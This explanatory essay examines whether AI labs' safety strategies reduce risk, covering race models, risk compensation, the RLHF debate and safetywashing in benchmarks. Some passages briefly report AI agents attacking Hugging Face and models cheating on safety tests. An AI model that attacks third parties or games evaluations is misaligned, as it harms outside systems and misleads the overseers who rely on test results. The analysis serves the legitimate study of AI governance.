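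Anthropic's example may have helped put embedded evaluators on the agenda, but the labs were also reacting to the same events. Ball says Amodei changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had announced tighter controls in August, before Amodei's essay appeared. It is also much easier for a rival to support evaluators publicly than to give them access. This case is more recent than the safety frameworks, and there is less evidence so far that other labs have followed.

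### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, argues that the strategy has made it harder for the company to cooperate with the labs it wants to influence. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (November 2026), Zarkesh describes leaving partly because of doubts that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

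The argument starts from the belief, which Zarkesh considers sincere, that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. To anyone who believes this, keeping Anthropic ahead looks altruistic, and compromises that keep it ahead are easier to justify. Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

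The same belief affects how Anthropic sees other labs. The company justifies advancing frontier AI largely by saying it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. That justification would weaken if OpenAI turned out to be trustworthy, so people at Anthropic have an incentive to think badly of OpenAI's intentions. Zarkesh says this incentive is personal as well as institutional, because altruistic people find it painful to consider that their work may have done harm.

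In the letter, Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation and the precedents it has set for transparency. Zarkesh praises recent sacrifices that no rival had to match, including embedded evaluators, a delay to the next frontier training run, and the transfer of many capabilities researchers to safety. These sacrifices count against the idea that Anthropic will always put its lead first, but Zarkesh finds them hard to weigh against the added pressure on OpenAI and Google and the damage to cooperation.

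A lab that has an incentive to distrust a rival may still be right to do so. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, which labs could use to agree on a pace of development. Zarkesh calls this a true olive branch, since labs guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that others would reciprocate, but also admits that OpenAI may favour the measure because it suits its competitive position. Rivals' suspicion could therefore be partly right and still prevent an agreement. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) says that Anthropic's safety standards may have limited reach without trust between labs.

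Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the letter publicly. But on 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, followed OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own perplexity figures. He also offered to collaborate, while arguing that the measure is easy to game.

### When helping the more careful lab backfires

Anthropic's supporters might assume that any advantage for the more careful lab makes the world safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, tested this assumption with a mathematical model of a race. Each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance, which makes it more likely to win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. If only the winner can cause a disaster, then for two labs

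chance of a safe outcome = q₁σ₁ + q₂σ₂

where q is a lab's chance of winning and σ is the chance that all goes well if it wins. The researchers calculated how each lab would best respond to the other, then gave one of them cheaper computing power. They called a lab more safety-conscious if it believed that safety takes more effort to achieve.

Subsidising a much more safety-conscious lab was typically better for safety than subsidising its competitor, but subsidising a lab that was only somewhat more safety-conscious often made a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues explain the likely mechanism in a variant of the model where labs differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. The subsidy puts pressure on the other lab, which moves resources from safety to performance to keep up. The more careful lab may not be able to make up for the lost safety.

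The two examples below use invented numbers to show why the size of the difference matters. In both, the careful lab has a 90% chance of a safe outcome if it wins, and help raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%.

| The rival is | Rival's safety before → after | Overall chance of a safe outcome before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat less careful | 60% → 40% | 75% → 70% |
| Far less careful | 10% → 5% | 50% → 56% |

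The somewhat less careful rival has a lot of safety to cut, and those cuts outweigh the benefit of the careful lab winning more often. But because the far less careful rival has almost none left to cut, its lower chance of winning matters more.

Anthropic and OpenAI look closer to the first case. OpenAI's newest models cheat less than Anthropic's on Gray Swan's tests, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. These facts don't measure how much OpenAI cares about safety overall, but they are evidence against treating it as a lab with nothing to lose. The gap between Anthropic and some other competitors may be wider.

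The model leaves out the ways the race to the top is supposed to work, since its labs don't copy each other's practices, compete for idealistic recruits or inspire laws. It therefore includes the disadvantage of leading that Amodei acknowledges, but not the imitation that his strategy needs to outweigh it. The result about much more careful labs also fails if any lab can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. And when safety barely reduces performance, labs of similar ability in the model keep safety high despite competing closely. A zero or negative alignment tax would then provide much of the incentive for safety that Amodei expects from reputation.

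### An experiment with people in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave under this kind of pressure. The researchers paired online participants, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more units of money whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units.

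Unsafe choices also created a risk that the winner would lose all their earnings. This risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that people would play safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then explored other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was that people responded to their opponent. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

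The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds where both players chose safely, each step behind went with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. This was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern largely disappeared when either player had just chosen unsafely. The researchers hadn't planned this test, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

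If the stronger finding also holds for AI labs, Anthropic can make its rivals more careful by being careful itself, but one careless lab can also make the others careless. The players, however, saw exactly what their opponent had done after every round. Labs see much less of each other's safety work, so rivals may do little to imitate a careful lab unless outsiders, such as embedded evaluators, can confirm what it is doing.

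## Whether alignment work that improves AI brings danger sooner

A profitable alignment method may spread because customers want it or because a respected lab sets an example, but it could still do harm if it helps people build dangerous AI sooner. A capabilities externality is a gain in general capability that safety research produces as a side effect. Amodei accepts that a leading lab speeds up the whole field, and a popular alignment method could do the same.

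In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development as a way to think about such trade-offs. He thought nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He argued that they should slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines and diagnostic tests should arrive before new biological weapons.

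In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute points out that people often disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield defends a country, but it may also make that country more willing to strike first. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because it could help control nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would now agree.

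Nielsen also asks how to make markets favour protective technology. They already do when customers face an obvious and immediate danger. The Comet was the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in its first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on third parties. Nielsen suggests taxes on risk, an investment fund for protective technology and better ways to pay for public goods, but admits to having made little progress. If the alignment tax is negative, customers would pay for alignment without any subsidy because it makes the product better, but that product could bring both safety and danger closer.

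### Two profitable methods with opposite effects

Suppose dangerous AI is 48 months away and adequate safety is 60 months away, so for 12 months people could build dangerous AI without knowing how to make it safe. Method A, which brings safety forward by 8 months and danger by 3, would shorten that gap to 7 months, while Method B, which brings safety forward by 3 months and danger by 8, would lengthen it to 17.

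| | Dangerous AI arrives after | Adequate safety arrives after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 48 months | 60 months | 12 months |
| Method A | 45 months | 52 months | 7 months |
| Method B | 40 months | 57 months | 17 months |

Both methods improve AI and could have the same negative alignment tax, but only A helps. Even A leaves governments three months less to prepare.

A lab couldn't tell from sales and test scores which kind of method it had. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. There is some reason to expect methods like B, because a better-aligned model is a better research assistant, and labs can use it for both capability and safety research. But according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), safety is harder to measure, so it may also be harder to speed up with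 AI.

### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF is the best historical test, because alignment researchers helped to develop it and the whole industry adopted it. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends the work he did on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Before then, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same machinery, so researchers had to get RLHF working before they could test those methods or find out how RLHF fails.

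Christiano thinks safety work sped up AI capabilities only a little, because few people work on safety and they aren't trying to speed AI up. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

He published the essay shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which reached about 100 million monthly users within two months. In the comments, one critic argued that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, or 2–5% of the total for the year. He and the critic then estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result.

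| Estimate by | Cause | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| The critic | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

The critic's estimate is higher partly because much of the new money would go directly towards very powerful AI, and partly because more companies would join the race. All three figures are guesses, and the last two are for ChatGPT as a whole, not just RLHF.

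It is also uncertain how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano gave more credit to the free chat interface and the stronger underlying model. He thought training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well, because he had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and one trained without it. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to lack RLHF and which the critic thought behaved too badly to be a viable product. But outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter blamed its behavior on poor training data.

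Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. A commenter replied that in that case his work had made no difference. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently does matter. Labs would still have raced without RLHF, probably using cruder methods that gave developers less control over what they rewarded. The right comparison is therefore between a race with RLHF and one with its likely substitute.

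This defence has a weakness. If the substitute would have worked nearly as well, RLHF did little to speed up the race, but it may also have done little for safety. Some commenters thought plain imitation was safer because it keeps a model closer to what people write. Christiano thought they were probably wrong, but wasn't sure.

Another criticism is that RLHF hides deeper failures, because a lab may stop worrying once the problems raters can see are gone. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models without RLHF, that RLHF helps them create realistic examples of the deeper failures, and that labs would otherwise have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes. He was more convinced by the objection that the more ambitious methods needed models roughly 100 times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop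 RLHF.

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen argues that practical alignment work speeds up AI development by making AI more attractive to investors and governments. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen adds that others can use the same techniques to build models with fewer safeguards. If so, an alignment method may advance safety less than its inventors expect, because it makes AI safer only at the labs that use it carefully.

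If RLHF brought danger forward by a few days, it was worthwhile as long as it brought adequate safety forward by slightly more. If it caused most of a 16-week acceleration, it had to bring adequate safety forward by several months. Neither side estimated how far RLHF brought safety forward, so the dispute doesn't show whether RLHF was more like method A or method B.

### When labs spend a safety gain on performance

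Even if a safety method has no direct effect on capability, it can fail to reduce risk because people respond by taking more risks. This is called risk compensation, and it can happen whether the method makes each step safer or only makes it seem safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, the evidence is especially strong for NASCAR racing, but many studies in other areas have found little or no effect. The essay suggests that RLHF may be an example, if more reliable models made labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

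In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) present the problem as a puzzle. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every lab learns the method. Yet several years later, the systems labs deploy are just as risky as before.

The explanation starts from the best performance a lab can achieve at each level of safety. After the breakthrough, a lab can be safer at its old performance or perform better at its old level of risk. A lab that fears losing to its rivals has a strong reason to choose performance. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, says that competition can eliminate the whole benefit.

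Alignment work that improves AI is most likely to bring danger sooner when labs are holding back for fear of accidents, because a safety gain then lets them push performance further. It reduces risk when labs have reached the point where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Small safety breakthroughs may therefore not reduce risk until a large one takes labs to that point. Safety research can help most when labs are careless, because careless labs have already reached it.

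Some safety methods with a negative alignment tax would move the boundary outwards by making better performance possible, but the model doesn't include such methods. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation when the boundary moves this way, though probably less than when labs are far from it.

*Notes on risk compensation* shows that the effect doesn't require competition. In its simplest model, other people do some safety work, and a single lab then decides how capable to make its AI. The lab maximises

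e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

where C is capability, S is the amount of safety work, and e^(−C/S) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The number k is how much better the lab thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe. Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k, as long as S is larger than k. The figures below use k = 1.

| Safety work | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same chance if capability stays at 1 |
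|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

Each time safety work doubles, the lab more than doubles capability in response, which makes catastrophe more likely. If a rule or a technical limit holds capability at 1, the same work makes everyone safer. The essay predicts that in most real cases labs will offset only part of the safety gain, because extra capability is worth only so much and labs take time to respond. It recommends safety work that protects the systems labs were going to release anyway, without also making much more capable systems safe enough to release.

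One commenter doubted that risk compensation applies to AI, because labs didn't seem to be holding back much. The essay's author mostly agreed, but thought this could change. It did to some extent in 2026, when Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos models and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A new safety method could lead labs to release such models sooner, so risk compensation is now a more realistic concern.

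### Better safety leaves the prize for arriving first

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three labs, using illustrative numbers. The dangerous period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research uses another 5% and builds up knowledge that makes all later development less dangerous, so slower progress leaves more time to gain that knowledge.

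In the model, the racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6%.

The labs race because an earlier arrival improves their odds of winning a commercial prize, while each counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

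N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, a measure that adds up the danger over time. Under the common rule the threshold is r alone, or 0.25 points, because the labs arrive together and slowing down costs none of them the prize.

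Safety does not appear in the formula. Better safety makes the period less dangerous, but it doesn't reduce the reward for arriving first. A further month of delay would then remove less danger, so the labs speed up. The table shows what happens when a regulator makes every lab spend more on safety.

| Computing power spent on safety | Spent on capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on speed |
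|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In this model, labs with a 25% safety share put everything else into capability research. More productive safety research leads them to race faster, which offsets part of its benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. For larger improvements, faster racing cancels up to 34% of the safety gain. Risk compensation is therefore partial, and safety research is still well worth doing. One lab slowing down by itself helps much less than a common rule. If it adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord's voluntary audits to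 reduce risk without slowing the race.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes labs race at that speed, so these numbers aren't forecasts. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule cuts it to 3.8%, a much smaller fall in percentage points than from 75%. The rule is also extreme, since it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

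The model also fixes each lab's spending shares for the whole period, leaves out revenue from customers during it, and assumes that the danger ends when the period does. It has no negative alignment tax, because safety research in the model does not make AI more capable. If safety research did, it would itself bring the later, more dangerous stages forward.

### Capability gains labelled as safety gains

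Labs can't tell method A from method B if their safety tests mainly measure capability. Safetywashing means presenting capability progress as safety progress, intentionally or not. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how easily this could happen with the benchmarks of the time.

The researchers first gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single combination of test results that best separated the models. Among 26 chat models, this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on capability matched their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They counted any correlation below 40%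 as low, including negative ones. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

In the table below, a higher score on each test means a safer model.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
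| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

A lab could probably improve its scores on the first three by training a larger model, but more capable models did worse on the last two. About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely tied to capability. They also complained that "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI that surpasses them, had increasingly come to mean step-by-step feedback, or process supervision, that improved mathematics scores. This directly challenges the view that process supervision is a safety success because models trained with it solve more problems.

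The choice of measure can matter as much as the property being measured. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and it had a 95.5% correlation with capability. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues recommend designing tests to exclude capability in this way and reporting each new test's correlation with it.

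A high correlation between safety and capability suggests that the safety problem will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers could do more good elsewhere. The safety gain may still be real, because more capable models may be safer in that respect. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is useful. Researchers also can't learn what a particular method does by comparing different models. They have to apply the method to one model and measure safety and capability before and after.

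Later work suggests that the link between safety scores and general knowledge depends on the measure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The headline score correlated 76% with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised correlated only 16%. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score. The same 18 models also ranked differently on the three tests that most models completed, so a lab could look safe or unsafe depending on which result it published.

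Some safety gains seem to be separate from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety-specific training made agents much less vulnerable than general capability gains would predict. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a newer model can be more dangerous because it can do more. GPT-2, for example, wasn't capable enough to help design a weapon. An alignment method that makes a model refuse more harmful requests can therefore still increase the danger if it also makes the model much more useful to anyone who gets past the refusals.
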